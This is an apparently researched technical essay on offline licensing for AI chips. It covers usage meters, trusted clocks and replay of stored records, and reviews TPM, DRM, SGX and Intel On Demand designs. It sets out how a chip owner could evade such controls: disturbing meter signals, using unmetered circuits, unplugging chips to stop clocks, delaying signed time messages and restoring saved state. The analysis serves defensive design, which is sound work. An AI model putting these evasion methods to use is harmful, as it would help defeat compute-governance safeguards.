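# Trusted time and usage counting for offline licensing of AI chips

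## Counting use: cycles, operations and powered time

Offline licensing is a proposal that an AI chip should stop working, or slow down, unless it holds a valid licence. The licence is a digitally signed message that lets one chip do a stated amount of work, or work for a stated time, without a standing network connection. Whoever signs licences is the issuer, which could be a regulator, a chipmaker or several bodies jointly. Such a scheme could disable stolen or smuggled chips, or help to limit very large training runs.

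The chip enforces the licence itself, even though it is in its owner's hands. The issuer signs each licence with a private key, which it keeps secret, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't create signatures. The chip then records the licence's ID number, so that it won't accept the same licence twice, and adds the licensed use to its allowance, the amount of use it has left. A meter measures use and reduces the allowance. It can be a circuit or part of the chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and runs its management functions. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip needs another licence.

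The meter has to count use in the same unit as the allowance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists wall-clock time, uptime, energy, clock cycles, multiply-accumulate operations and several kinds of data transfer as candidates. The choice matters because an owner will use less of whatever the meter counts, often without giving up much AI work.

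### What each unit measures

A clock cycle is one repetition of the electrical signal that synchronizes a chip's circuits. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposed a firmware-based design for offline licensing that counts cycles, because they track time in use more closely than the alternatives and every AI chip can already count them. Chips also tend to have several clocks, so comparing them might expose tampering. The design was meant only to turn a chip on or off, so a finer measure would add little.

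A cycle count doesn't measure how much the chip does in each cycle, which varies a great deal. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, cite peak rates for NVIDIA's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres: 19.5 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 312 trillion in 16-bit and 624 trillion in 8-bit integers. At a fixed clock speed, an owner who switches from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers gets up to 32 times as many operations from each cycle. The 8-bit operations are less precise, so the gain in useful work is smaller, but none of it shows up in the cycle count. For work that mostly waits on memory, the owner can also lower the count by slowing the processor's clock and leaving the memory at full speed, so that fewer cycles pass during the waiting.

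Counting arithmetic operations is closer to what regulators have written into law. The EU AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer an operation count as the trigger for a pause on large training runs because it is clear and consistent across systems.

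A meter can still easily count the wrong operations. If it is wired only to the floating-point units, it will record nothing while the chip works in 8-bit integers. A meter that covers every format has to weight them. Counting every operation equally favors wide, precise formats, while making wider operations count for more can favor narrow ones. The count also includes wasted effort, such as results that a program computes twice to save memory. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that algorithmic progress keeps lowering the amount of computation a given capability needs, and no circuit on the chip can correct for that.

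A count of memory transfers measures the movement of a model's weights, intermediate results and training data. For many AI workloads, this movement limits speed more than arithmetic does. The count misses computation on data already held close to the chip's arithmetic units. An owner can do more arithmetic per byte transferred by processing larger batches or by reusing each number more often before fetching the next. Storing each number in half as many bits also halves the bytes transferred. Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep the ratio of arithmetic to memory operations for secondary checks, because it is too complex and variable to serve as a legal trigger.

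Powered-on time is the crudest unit and probably the easiest to explain to a customer. It measures how long the chip has been on but not how heavily it was used. An owner can therefore get the most from an allowance by never letting the chip idle and by raising the clock speed where cooling allows. A cycle meter removes the second advantage, because a faster clock uses up the allowance faster. A chip can also sit in storage for a year with its powered-time allowance intact, so a licence that must lapse on a calendar date also needs a trusted clock, one that the owner can't set back, stop or slow unnoticed.

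Energy would be a poor unit for a licence, though it may be worth having as a cross-check. Every operation uses energy, but the amount depends on the number format, the data and the supply voltage, all of which the owner controls. Kimpson and colleagues measured A100s to find out how much hidden work an outside power meter could rule out. In the worst case, it could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, and a schedule they built to match the expected energy hid at least 0.41 of that capacity. Under much stricter conditions, including an inspector who could rerun the declared work, the worst case fell to 0.059.

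### From a licence to a training run

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which last about 11.6 days at 1 GHz (a billion cycles per second) or 5.8 days at 2 GHz. If the chip runs at 2 GHz and performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, the licence permits about 2×10^20 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations would then need about 500,000 licences.

The last figure doesn't depend on clock speed. If the chip does the same work in each cycle, slowing it makes the licence last longer but leaves the total unchanged. The total depends instead on the number of useful operations per cycle, which is 200,000 in the example.

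| Useful operations per cycle | Operations per licence | Licences for 10^25 operations | Licences for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5×10^19 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 200,000 | 2×10^20 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 500,000 | 5×10^20 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^21 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

An A100 could not meet these assumptions in 16-bit arithmetic, because its peak of 3.12×10^14 operations per second is below the assumed useful rate. A chip in the class of NVIDIA's later H100, with a peak near 10^15, meets them at 40 per cent of peak. Two gigahertz is near the top of the range in which such chips run. More recent accelerators do more operations per cycle, so the lower rows of the table fit them better, and a fixed cycle allowance permits more computation with each generation. To keep the amount of computation constant, an issuer would have to reduce the licence's cycle allowance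 for each new chip model.

Needing half a million licences would not seriously hinder a 10^26-operation run on a large cluster. O'Gara and colleagues put the size of some frontier developers' training clusters at more than 100,000 H100s, and 100,000 chips need only five licences each, enough for 29 days. An issuer who routinely supplies a month's licences to a cluster of that size has therefore already permitted such a run, even if no one requested it.

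The legal threshold applies to a training run, but each meter counts the use of only one chip. A hundred thousand chips use up their allowances at the same rate whether they run separate small jobs or train one enormous model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a way to combine the counts. Each accelerator adds the operations it has performed to those of the other accelerators whose data went into its result, and updates the total as data arrives. The method needs no cluster-wide tally, which helps when some accelerators drop out unexpectedly. The records would add around 30 megabytes to transfers that are commonly gigabytes in size. The method is much more complex than a cycle counter, because every chip has to rely on the totals it receives from the others. Petrie's choice to count cycles is a good one for disabling stolen or smuggled chips, which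 doesn't require combined totals. A cap on training runs does require them, unless the issuer limits runs indirectly by rationing the licences that each owner can hold.

### How a meter comes to undercount

Much of the counting hardware already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), citing a RAND report, notes that the H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. Engineers added them to find bugs and slow code, and a user can reset them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone with privileged control of the host computer can also forge or suppress their readings. A licence meter would have to refuse resets except at permitted times, such as when a new licence is accepted.

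An attacker who cannot reset the stored count may still be able to interfere with the measurement. Petrie's 2024 analysis considers an attacker who disturbs the signal wires the meter depends on, so that the chip keeps working while the count falls behind. This attack breaks the assumption that the meter and the working circuits receive the same signal. It takes physical access and skill, and the attacker has to repeat it on every chip. Petrie regards this kind of tampering as difficult to prevent in general.

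Software may also avoid being counted, without any physical tampering, if some part of the chip can do useful work outside the metered path. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, addresses this problem for a more ambitious design, in which thousands of small security blocks sit among the chip's working circuits. Each block holds its own allowance, subtracts one for every operation it authorises and stops the circuit it controls at zero. A program that used only ungated circuits would use none of this allowance. Petrie proposes auditing the physical layout to make sure that every route for calculation and data passes through several blocks. The chip's designer would have to do this before manufacture, and a gap found afterwards would be hard to close.

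Firmware must also compare the meter with the allowance often enough, though infrequent checks are less of a danger than checks an owner can avoid indefinitely. At 2 GHz, a check once a second lets a chip overrun a 10^15-cycle licence by at most two parts in a million, and an hourly check by less than one per cent. To make the check hard to avoid, Petrie suggested in 2024 that designers tie it to operations that happen constantly and that an attacker cannot easily switch off.

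The main defence against disturbed signals is to have more than one meter. The chip compares the readings and imposes a penalty if they disagree, such as discarding what remains of the current licence. Without that penalty, an attacker could keep trying until the readings matched. Petrie's 2025 design applies the same idea within a single block, using several copies of the allowance counter so that one edit to the circuit would not be enough. It also includes detectors that wipe the allowance when they sense an attempt to induce errors.

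Petrie's 2024 design sets no limit on how often a chip's meters may disagree by accident, but the size of modern clusters suggests one. If a training run on 100,000 chips stalls whenever one of them stops, and the operator tolerates one false forfeiture a month, each chip can have one about every 8,200 years. For a chip that compares its meters every second, that is roughly four false forfeitures per trillion comparisons. An operator with spare chips and frequent saved copies of the model might accept one a day, which would relax the limit thirtyfold. Metering thousands of blocks separately on each chip would tighten it again, by a factor of thousands if a fault in any one block spoiled the calculation.

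These requirements are severe, but a designer has some room. A wide tolerance weakens security only slightly. If the readings may differ by 5 per cent before the alarm, an attacker who stays within that limit can stretch 5.8 days to 6.1. The chip could also wait for several disagreements in a row before raising the alarm, which would give an attacker a few extra seconds. If a random fault spoils one comparison in 10,000, and the faults are independent, the chance that three given comparisons in a row all fail is one in a trillion.

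Comparing two usage meters can reveal tampering only if their readings have a stable relation. Cycle counts and arithmetic operation counts don't, because the ratio between them varies with the workload. Two counts of the same thing should agree closely, but if both depend on one clock signal, an attacker who slows that signal slows both counts, and the comparison doesn't reveal the tampering. Separate clocks avoid this weakness, but a GPU normally changes its processor's speed with load and temperature, so the comparison has to tolerate those changes and still detect tampering. The main design problem seems to be making the meters independent enough to expose tampering while keeping their readings in close agreement during normal use. Solving it would take measurements on actual chips.

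The penalty hurts a thief more than an honest owner. An honest owner loses half a licence on average, about three days of use in the 2 GHz example, and can ask the issuer for a replacement, which a thief cannot do. But a licensed owner may also cheat, and an issuer who replaces forfeited allowances without question lets that owner keep trying without penalty. The issuer would have to record forfeitures for each chip and treat chips with unusually many as suspicious.

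### Intel On Demand

The closest product to reach the market is Intel On Demand, earlier called Software Defined Silicon, which Intel offered on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. The processors left the factory with some functions dormant, and a licence switched them on. These functions included accelerators for encryption, data movement and load balancing, as well as options for managing disks. Customers could buy a permanent, one-time upgrade during manufacture or after purchase (the activation model), or pay by use through hardware providers such as HPE and Lenovo (the consumption model).

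The scheme described in Intel's technical documentation (2022) came close to an offline licence. Software passes a key certificate and then a licence to the processor through a small shared buffer called a mailbox. The licence contains a type (one-time or metered), a 64-bit identification number, the processor's serial number and a list of the features to enable. The processor authenticates the licence and limits the number of failed attempts between restarts. A licence in Petrie's 2024 design contains much the same information, plus an allowance.

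For metered use, the processor keeps what Intel calls a meter certificate. This contains a master reference counter, which records the total time the processor has had power, and a separate counter for each licensed group of features. All the counters use the same unit, 1,000 milliseconds by default. A billing party can therefore check them for consistency, since no feature should have run for longer than the processor. The coarse unit also keeps the counters small. Each occupies 32 bits, enough for about 136 years of seconds, while a 32-bit count of cycles at 2 GHz would overflow in about two seconds. Updating the stored records still wears out the memory that holds them, and the documentation describes warning flags at 50, 75 and 90 per cent of the memory's update limit.

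The processor also supports attestation, in which a chip signs a report about its own identity, firmware and state. An outside party can use a standard protocol to challenge the processor and obtain two signed hashes (short digital fingerprints), one of the memory region that holds the licences and one of the region that holds the meter certificate. A provider can then detect a meter report that someone altered on its way out. The signature does not show that the counter counted correctly, and attacks on signals and unmetered paths would target the count itself.

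Intel's system differs from an offline licence for AI chips in one large respect, which is that its counters go up and nothing in the documentation counts down. The published licence format has no field for an amount of use, and no step in it makes a feature stop after a set number of hours. On Demand measured consumption for billing. It is good evidence that a chipmaker can ship signed feature licences, protected usage counters and attested readings in a commercial processor, but much weaker evidence about a chip that has to cut off its own owner. The stakes also differed, because a customer who cheated the meter saved some fees and risked a dispute with a supplier, whereas someone holding a smuggled AI accelerator has no contract to lose.

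Intel has since abandoned the scheme. It archived the public repository on 10 November 2025 and, as TechSpot reported, plans no further support. *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Intel had largely stopped discussing the programme in public. The company gave little explanation. TechRadar attributes the failure to customers who refused to pay extra for functions already built into chips they had bought, and Intel was also cutting costs and archiving other open-source projects at the time. These reasons are commercial and don't show whether the meter was secure. Years on the market may not have tested it very hard, because anyone who broke it had little to gain. The customers' resentment may be more relevant to AI chips, because buyers of a chip that needs permission to run would have to accept considerably more than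 Intel asked of its customers.

### How mature on-chip metering is

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, grades 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance as currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, or speculative. It grades on-chip metering of operations as "requires R&D", which Ansari defines as technically plausible but without working prototypes. The taxonomy cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that development at a leading chip firm would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

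Ansari distinguishes three ways of building such a meter. Petrie's security blocks, scattered across the chip, offer redundancy but are exposed because no single boundary protects them. A separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure is easier to harden, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through it would reduce performance. Adapting the existing performance counters would be cheapest and, in Ansari's judgement, weakest against a hostile owner. Ansari favours the adapted counters for domestic rules with cooperative providers, and the enclosed processor for international agreements.

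The grade applies to counting operations on AI accelerators. It comes from a review of published proposals that took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. A plain cycle counter in firmware is easier to build. In 2024 Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. Intel's product is also consistent with the grade because it counted seconds of feature use on a general-purpose processor.

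Recent experiments have mostly aimed to measure use without a trusted meter. Monfared and colleagues assumed that both the GPU and its host computer might be hostile. In their method, a remote challenger sends the GPU randomised tasks, such as hash puzzles, long chains of squaring that resist parallel work and large matrix multiplications, then checks the answers and times the replies. Another test checks whether data is stored in the GPU's own memory. Slow answers suggest that the chip is busy with something else. Real workloads measurably changed the timings, but the researchers present the results as indicators of use, not proof. The method also needs a challenger in regular contact with the chip, which an offline licence is meant to avoid.

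A software demonstration from the Future of Life Institute is closer to licensing. It lets the owner of an AI model lease it for use on someone else's computers, with a protected record of consumption and an off-switch. It runs on ordinary Intel processors inside SGX, Intel's protected area for sensitive programs. Its makers say it is currently too slow to deploy and still needs mitigations for specific hardware attacks.

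## Telling the time without a network

A licence for a number of clock cycles has no date on it, so an owner who saves it in March can still use it in December. Petrie calls this stockpiling. It matters most when an issuer stops signing licences, because the ones owners have already saved will still work. An issuer might stop because an inspection found chips missing or a new model turned out to have dangerous abilities.

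### Licences saved for later

Petrie proposes that, before signing more licences for a chip, the issuer require an attestation that the chip has used the earlier ones. The owner could then never hold more unused licences than the issuer had chosen to allow.

That amount can still be large. In the 2 GHz example, five licences per chip were enough for a 10^26-operation run on 100,000 chips. Even one licence per chip would let the owner run another 2×10^25 operations after the issuer stops granting licences, which is above the EU's threshold. Petrie leaves the number of licences to the issuer, who has to weigh the burden of frequent renewals against the ability to halt chips in an emergency.

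The attestation should also report the chip's remaining allowance, as well as the licence IDs it has used. In Petrie's design, a chip records a licence ID as used when it accepts the licence, before doing any of the licensed work. A list of used IDs would therefore look the same for a chip that has nearly exhausted its latest licence and for one that has just loaded it.

Even then, unused licences never expire. An owner could keep 10,000 spare chips in a warehouse, each with one unused licence, and have 2×10^24 operations available years later. The natural alternative is to make licences expire on a set date, whether or not they have been used, but the chip then needs a way to tell the date.

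### Kinds of time and ways to falsify a clock

Calendar time is the date and hour that everyone else uses. Elapsed time is the time since some event, such as the activation of a licence, and it passes whether or not the chip is on. Powered-on time passes only while the chip has power. Suppose an owner activates three licences at noon on 1 March. The first ends at noon on 31 March, the second 30 days after activation, and the third after 720 powered hours. If the chip runs without a break, all three end at the same moment. If someone switches it off for a day during that period, the third licence ends a day later than the other two.

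An owner can gain time by setting a clock back, stopping it or slowing it. The effect depends on the terms of the licence.

| The licence ends | Owner sets the clock back | Clock stops while the chip is off | Clock stops or slows while the chip works |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a calendar date | An expired licence becomes valid again | The licence outlives its date by the time spent off | The licence outlives its date by the time lost |
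| A fixed time after activation | The owner regains time already spent | The licence lasts longer by the time spent off | The licence lasts longer by the time lost |
| After a number of powered hours | The owner regains hours already spent | No gain | The owner gets extra hours of work |
| After a number of cycles | No gain | No gain | No gain, unless the interference also affects the meter |

Unplugging a chip is much easier than interfering with its clock while the chip keeps working. Unplugging takes no skill and is as easy with 10,000 chips as with one. Interfering with the clock generally takes physical access to each chip, much like attacks on a usage meter's signal wires. Ordinary clock inaccuracy is a small problem by comparison, since a quartz oscillator that is off by 50 parts per million gains or loses about two minutes in 30 days.

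Setting a clock forward only makes licences expire sooner, so it doesn't help a cheating owner, but it can do real harm to an honest one.

### What a signed time message proves

A signed message from the issuer or a time server can prove to the chip that a stated time has been reached, but not how long ago. The chip checks the signature, so the owner can't invent a time. But the owner carries the message to the chip and can hold it back for a day or a year, and the chip can't detect the delay from the message.

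A signed message alone gives a chip only a lower bound on the time. To be sure that a licence expiring on 31 March is still valid, the chip needs an upper bound, which means evidence that the date is no later than 31 March.

A chip can get an upper bound by sending out a nonce, a number that it uses only once, and accepting only a signed reply that contains it. The signer must have produced the reply after the chip sent the nonce. Let T be the time stated in the reply, s the number of seconds the chip counted while it waited, and e the number it has counted since. If the chip's oscillator may run fast or slow by a fraction δ, then

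T + e/(1+δ) ≤ time now ≤ T + (s+e)/(1−δ).

Delaying the reply makes s larger and the upper bound later, so the owner gains nothing by it. But every term in the upper bound other than T depends on the chip's own oscillator, which stops when it loses power. If it stops for an unknown period, the chip can no longer calculate the upper bound.

Suppose an issuer signs a licence at noon on 1 March. The licence includes the time of signing and expires at noon on 31 March. The chip has no battery. It saves its clock reading when it loses power, never accepts a time earlier than one it has already reached, and does not use nonces.

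The owner waits until noon on 20 March to deliver the licence. The chip has no proof of any time later than 1 March, so its clock starts there, 19 days slow. If the chip then runs without a break, it stops on 19 April instead of 31 March. If the owner switches it off on 30 March, after ten days of work, and stores it until 1 September, the clock reads 11 March when the power returns. The licence then has 20 days left, so the chip works until 21 September, 174 days after the licence should have expired.

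In both cases the chip works for 30 days in total. The clock limits how long the chip can run, but not the date on which it stops, so a calendar licence on this chip is in effect a licence for powered time. The clock still prevents an owner who holds a dozen licences signed on 1 March from running them one after another, because they all expire at the same clock reading. But the issuer could get much the same protection without a clock by never leaving more than 30 days of use outstanding.

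Sending more time messages doesn't change this. A message signed on 1 September would move the clock forward and end the licence at once, but an owner who has been cut off has no reason to deliver it. The method therefore fails with the owners the expiry date was meant to stop. It does work well with owners who keep renewing, because each new licence carries its own signing time, which corrects the clock without a separate message.

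To enforce a real expiry date, a designer therefore has to keep the oscillator powered at all times or make the chip obtain a fresh signed reply after every loss of power. The second option reduces the network independence that makes offline licensing attractive.

### The clock in a trusted platform module

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security processor found in most modern PCs and many servers. Its clock is a useful model because the TPM standard describes the clock's weaknesses in unusual detail. The description below follows the *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry body. TCG has revised the standard several times since then, and its *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists Version 185, of March 2026, as the latest edition.

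The TPM keeps two timers, Time and Clock, that count milliseconds. Time measures how long the timing circuit has had power and returns to zero when the power goes. Clock advances at the same rate but survives a power loss, because the TPM saves it at intervals to nonvolatile memory, which keeps its contents without power (volatile memory loses them), and reloads it at the next start. To limit wear on the memory, the interval can be as long as 2^22 milliseconds, about 70 minutes. At that interval, a year of continuous operation takes about 7,500 writes, compared with 7.7 million when saving every four seconds, the standard's example of a shorter interval.

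Before a planned shutdown, software notifies the TPM, which then saves the exact value of Clock. If the power fails without warning, Clock restarts from the last saved value and may repeat readings that the TPM has already reported. To signal this, the TPM clears a "safe" flag when it restarts. It sets the flag again at the next periodic save, by which point Clock can no longer repeat earlier readings.

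The TPM also keeps two counts of interruptions. The reset count goes up each time the TPM starts afresh. The restart count goes up after lesser interruptions, such as suspension, and returns to zero at a full reset. The TPM includes both counts in its signed reports, along with Clock and the safe flag. Someone who compares two reports can therefore tell whether Clock may have fallen behind real time between them, though not by how much.

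Authorised software can set Clock forward, and normally has to, because Clock loses time whenever the machine is off. The TPM does not allow software to set it back, since that would revive expired keys. Clock goes back only when a new owner clears the TPM, which resets it to zero. TCG considers this harmless where the keys that depended on Clock disappear at the same time. On a licensed AI chip, the clock is meant to restrain the owner, so clearing would have to cancel every licence, or the chip should have no command for clearing.

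TCG acknowledges that an adversary who holds the machine can "effectively stop the passage of time" for keys that have not yet expired, though expired keys stay expired. The attack works because the adversary can turn the TPM off before it saves its clock. To exploit this on a licensed AI chip with the same kind of clock, the owner would have to restart the chip abruptly at least every 70 minutes. If reloading a training run from its last saved copy took ten minutes, the owner would lose about a seventh of the chip's working time, which someone with no other way to run the chip might well accept. Unlike the chip in the 30-day example, a chip restarted this way would have no limit on its total powered time.

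The standard suggests limiting restarts as well as time, for example by allowing access for 20 minutes or two reboots. It may be better for licensing to copy how the TPM treats some of its counters. After an unplanned shutdown, the TPM raises such a counter to the highest value it could have reached since the last save. TCG decided against this for Clock because each power cut would move Clock ahead of the real time, and nobody could set it back. A licence could tolerate that error more easily. With 70 minutes between saves, a chip that crashed once a day would lose at most 35 hours of a 30-day licence, or about 5 per cent. With four seconds between saves, it would lose about two minutes.

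The TPM's clock is also too inaccurate to enforce a licence on an unwilling owner. The standard requires a nominal rate within 15 per cent of real time and lets authorised software adjust that rate, and TCG puts the worst case at 32.5 per cent fast or slow. A 30-day licence would last 44 days on a clock that slow. TCG's analysis assumes that nobody attacks the TPM physically. TCG designed the clock for managed computers, whose administrators want the time to be right.

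### Clocks in DRM and software licensing

Film distributors and software vendors have long sold time-limited rights to people who can change the clock on their own devices. Microsoft's PlayReady, a digital rights management (DRM) system for video, distinguishes two kinds of clock. A secure clock takes its time from a trusted server, and the user can't set it. An anti-rollback clock is the device's ordinary clock combined with a saved record of the latest time seen. If the ordinary clock reads earlier than the record, the player refuses to use time-limited licences.

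OMA DRM 2.0, a standard for mobile phones, required connected devices to keep a separate "DRM Time" that the user couldn't change. If a licence server found that a device's time was wrong, it could send a signed timestamp tied to a nonce from the device. The user couldn't substitute an old timestamp because it wouldn't match the nonce.

Commercial licence managers for desktop software mostly rely on last-seen-time checks. They store the latest time recorded and block the software from running if the system clock falls behind it. Some also check the disk for files dated in the future, which suggest that someone has turned the clock back. Vendors who want stronger protection can supply a hardware key with its own battery-backed clock.

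A last-seen-time check detects only a clock that reads earlier than the record. It misses a clock that has stopped or that someone has set back to the moment of last use. By resetting the clock this way, someone who uses a 30-day trial for one hour a day could in principle stretch it to 720 days, so the calendar limit becomes a limit on hours of use, as with the unpowered chip. An owner may also be able to get around the check by restoring the record from an earlier copy of the disk.

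These checks may be adequate for the products they protect. Many media players and office computers go online regularly, and an extra month with a rented film costs the distributor little. A company that has lost its licences for 100,000 AI accelerators has far more to gain from cheating, and it can keep them off the network. Vendors of DRM and licensed software have shipped clocks that discourage casual cheating, but this is weak evidence that such clocks would stop owners with large budgets and physical control of the hardware.

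*Protected Clock Management Based Upon a Non-Trusted Persistent Time Source* (2012), a US patent, describes a way to recover trusted time without giving the trusted clock its own battery. The computer stores the difference between its protected clock and its system clock. After a power loss, it reads the system clock before the user can change it through the start-up settings, adds the stored difference and resets the protected clock. This works as long as the system clock keeps running and nobody alters it while the protected clock is off. If the system clock and its battery sit unprotected on the circuit board, an owner with simple tools can fairly easily stop or alter the clock.

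### Intel's trusted time and its withdrawal

Intel once offered something close to an offline trusted clock as part of SGX, which creates protected areas called enclaves. Enclaves have no trustworthy clock of their own, so Intel built a service to supply one on its sixth- and seventh-generation processors. Cen and Zhang's *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services* describes this service and gives DRM as an example of its use, where a player needs trusted time to enforce an expiry date and a monotonic counter, a stored number that can only increase, to limit the number of plays.

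The clock belonged to a separate controller with its own firmware, a battery-backed timer and protected storage. The controller and a special enclave verified each other's identity and then communicated over a secure session, which kept the operating system from altering the readings. The service returned the number of seconds since a reference point, and a program could subtract an earlier reading to find how much time had passed. The service didn't supply the date, so a program that needed calendar time had to ask a remote server.

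Each reading came with an "epoch" value that changed if the timer had been reset, for example during a battery replacement, or if the enclave was now paired with a different controller. Cen and Zhang advise programmers not to trust an interval that spans such a change. This design handles the chip in storage quite well, since the timer keeps counting while the computer is off and removing the battery changes the epoch. The programmer would still have to make the licence invalid after a change until the issuer supplied a new one, because otherwise removing the battery would restart the 30 days. An honest owner with a flat battery would also need a new licence.

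Intel later removed the service from all Linux platforms, starting with version 2.9 of the SGX development kit, but continued to support it on Windows 10, according to *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, an Intel support page last reviewed in August 2021. Another Intel support page notes that enclaves on server hardware don't have the service at all. Most AI accelerators run in Linux servers, so the service is missing where it would be needed for licensing.

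Intel's support page gives no reason for the removal, so we can't infer much from it about whether the clock was secure. According to the page, some cloud providers use a remote time source instead, and programmers can also look at the TPM's clock commands. In both cases an ordinary program outside the enclave has to fetch the reading and pass it in, and although that program can't forge a signed reading, it can deliver one late.

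### Research on trusted time for enclaves

Researchers have since tried to give enclaves a reliable clock without Intel's service. According to *TriHaRd* (2025), one protocol, T3E, takes its time from a TPM and caps how many times an enclave can use each timestamp. If the operating system holds back new timestamps, the program soon reaches the cap and stalls, so delaying them allows only a limited amount of use.

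*Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) instead uses a group of enclaves that act as clock servers for one another. Each enclave follows a counter in its processor. When the operating system interrupts an enclave, the enclave can detect the forced exit. It then treats its time as doubtful until it gets a new reference from another enclave or a remote time authority.

Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025) built a public version of Triad and attacked it in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*. They found that someone who controls a machine's operating system can change the speed of the enclave's clock on that machine at will. A fast clock does wider damage because honest machines that consult it can jump to times arbitrarily far in the future, and they then pass the error on to others.

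The attack on clock speed works against an enclave that estimates the speed of its counter from messages it exchanges with the time authority. If an attacker delays one of these messages, the estimate will be wrong. Suppose the enclave counts ticks between two messages sent an hour apart, and the attacker delays the second by six minutes. The enclave treats 66 minutes' worth of ticks as 60, so from then on its clock runs about 9 per cent slow and a 30-day licence lasts 33 days.

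*TriHaRd*, published in December 2025, changes the Triad protocol so that messages from other enclaves can no longer alter a machine's clock settings. The enclaves still compare their clocks to check for inconsistencies. In tests on one machine and on several, the new protocol mitigated the known attacks on Triad.

These protocols only partly fit offline licensing. They all need a time source outside the enclave, and Triad and TriHaRd also use a network. Comparing clocks between machines is most useful when an attacker controls only some of them, but the owner of a licensed cluster controls every host. An AI chip that kept time in its own protected hardware would avoid attacks that depend on the host's operating system. It would still be vulnerable to message delays if it used messages to set or calibrate its clock.

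### A clock inside the enclosure

The most demanding proposals put the clock behind the same physical protection as the rest of the licensing mechanism. The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* describes a design in which a secure processor next to each AI accelerator checks whether the work complies with agreed rules. One possible rule is that computations of a certain size require an unexpired licence. The design calls for a real-time clock that is covered by tamper detection and can resist attacks aimed at clocks.

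It also calls for the protection to keep working without external power. Its suggestions include batteries, a power supply during shipment (as refrigerated goods have) and a fail-safe that disables the chip if all power is lost.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report on the same design, lists secure timekeeping among ten desired properties, so that rules can depend on dates or durations. For example, the secure processor might block the accelerator unless the owner installs a firmware update every three months. If the timer ran only while the chip had power, an owner could store chips for years and then run them for up to three months under the old rules.

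A battery could close this gap. In the interim report's design, a battery keeps the tamper sensors working when the owner disconnects external power, and if the battery fails too, the tamper response permanently disables the accelerator. A clock on the same battery would keep running while the accelerator sat unplugged in a warehouse, and anyone who drained the battery to stop the clock would permanently disable the accelerator. However, an honest owner who neglects the battery could also lose an expensive accelerator.

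Such a clock would hardly need time messages. The manufacturer could set it once, and at 50 parts per million it would be off by only about two hours after five years. Heat can slow a quartz crystal further, but typically by about a hundred parts per million, which adds a few minutes to a 30-day licence. The clock's security would depend almost entirely on whether someone could open the enclosure and replace or stop the oscillator without setting off the tamper response. Judging by the public literature, Petrie and colleagues consider the best existing enclosures very hard to defeat, but they don't know whether a state could do it or what it would cost per device. Engineers would also have to adapt these enclosures for GPUs, which produce much more heat than the cryptographic processors they protect now.

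Some people who work on offline licensing think it is more promising to give the chip a memory that an attacker can't return to a chosen earlier value than to give it a reliable wall clock. This seems right for a first version. The chip needs protected memory anyway to record which licences it has used, whereas a trustworthy wall clock adds a battery and a sealed enclosure to every accelerator.

The clock's main advantage is making unused permission expire. It does not stop an owner from using a month's allowance as soon as the issuer stops signing, though the issuer can limit that allowance by keeping less unused permission outstanding. The case for a clock is stronger for an international agreement, where the parties may worry that a government will store licensed chips for years and switch them on after the agreement collapses.

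## Why a signed record can still be replayed

Every design so far relies on a record, stored with the chip, of which licences it has accepted, how much allowance remains and, if it has a clock, the latest time the clock has reached. The record has to survive a power cut, so it is kept in nonvolatile memory inside a machine the owner controls. An owner who can't forge a licence may still be able to change this record.

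A state reset returns that record to an earlier condition. It can be a restoration, which puts back a copy the owner saved earlier, or an erasure, which leaves the record blank.

### What a signature proves

Suppose a film player holds a licence for ten plays. It stores the number of plays left in a file, which it encrypts and signs with a key that never leaves the player. The owner copies the file, watches the film ten times and puts the copy back. The player decrypts the copy, finds its own valid signature and allows ten more plays.

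The signature shows that the player wrote the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is the latest record the player wrote. Encryption doesn't help either, because the owner can copy a file without reading it. Maheshwari, Vingralek and Shapiro of the DRM company InterTrust made this point in 2000 in *How to Build a Trusted Database System on Untrusted Storage*. In their example, a customer saves a copy of the local purchase database, buys some goods and then restores the copy, which erases the charges.

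The same thing can happen on an AI chip. Suppose the issuer numbers its licences in order, and the chip accepts only a licence whose ID is above the highest one it has recorded. The owner copies the record when it reads "highest used ID = 56". The chip then accepts licence 57, updates the record and runs for 5.8 days, as in the earlier 2 GHz example. If the owner restores the old copy and presents licence 57 again, the chip accepts it because 57 is higher than 56.

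Using the licence 63 times in this way would keep the chip running for a year. At the earlier figure of 2×10^20 operations per licence, 100,000 chips could perform about 1.3×10^27 operations in that year, even though the issuer had signed only one licence per chip.

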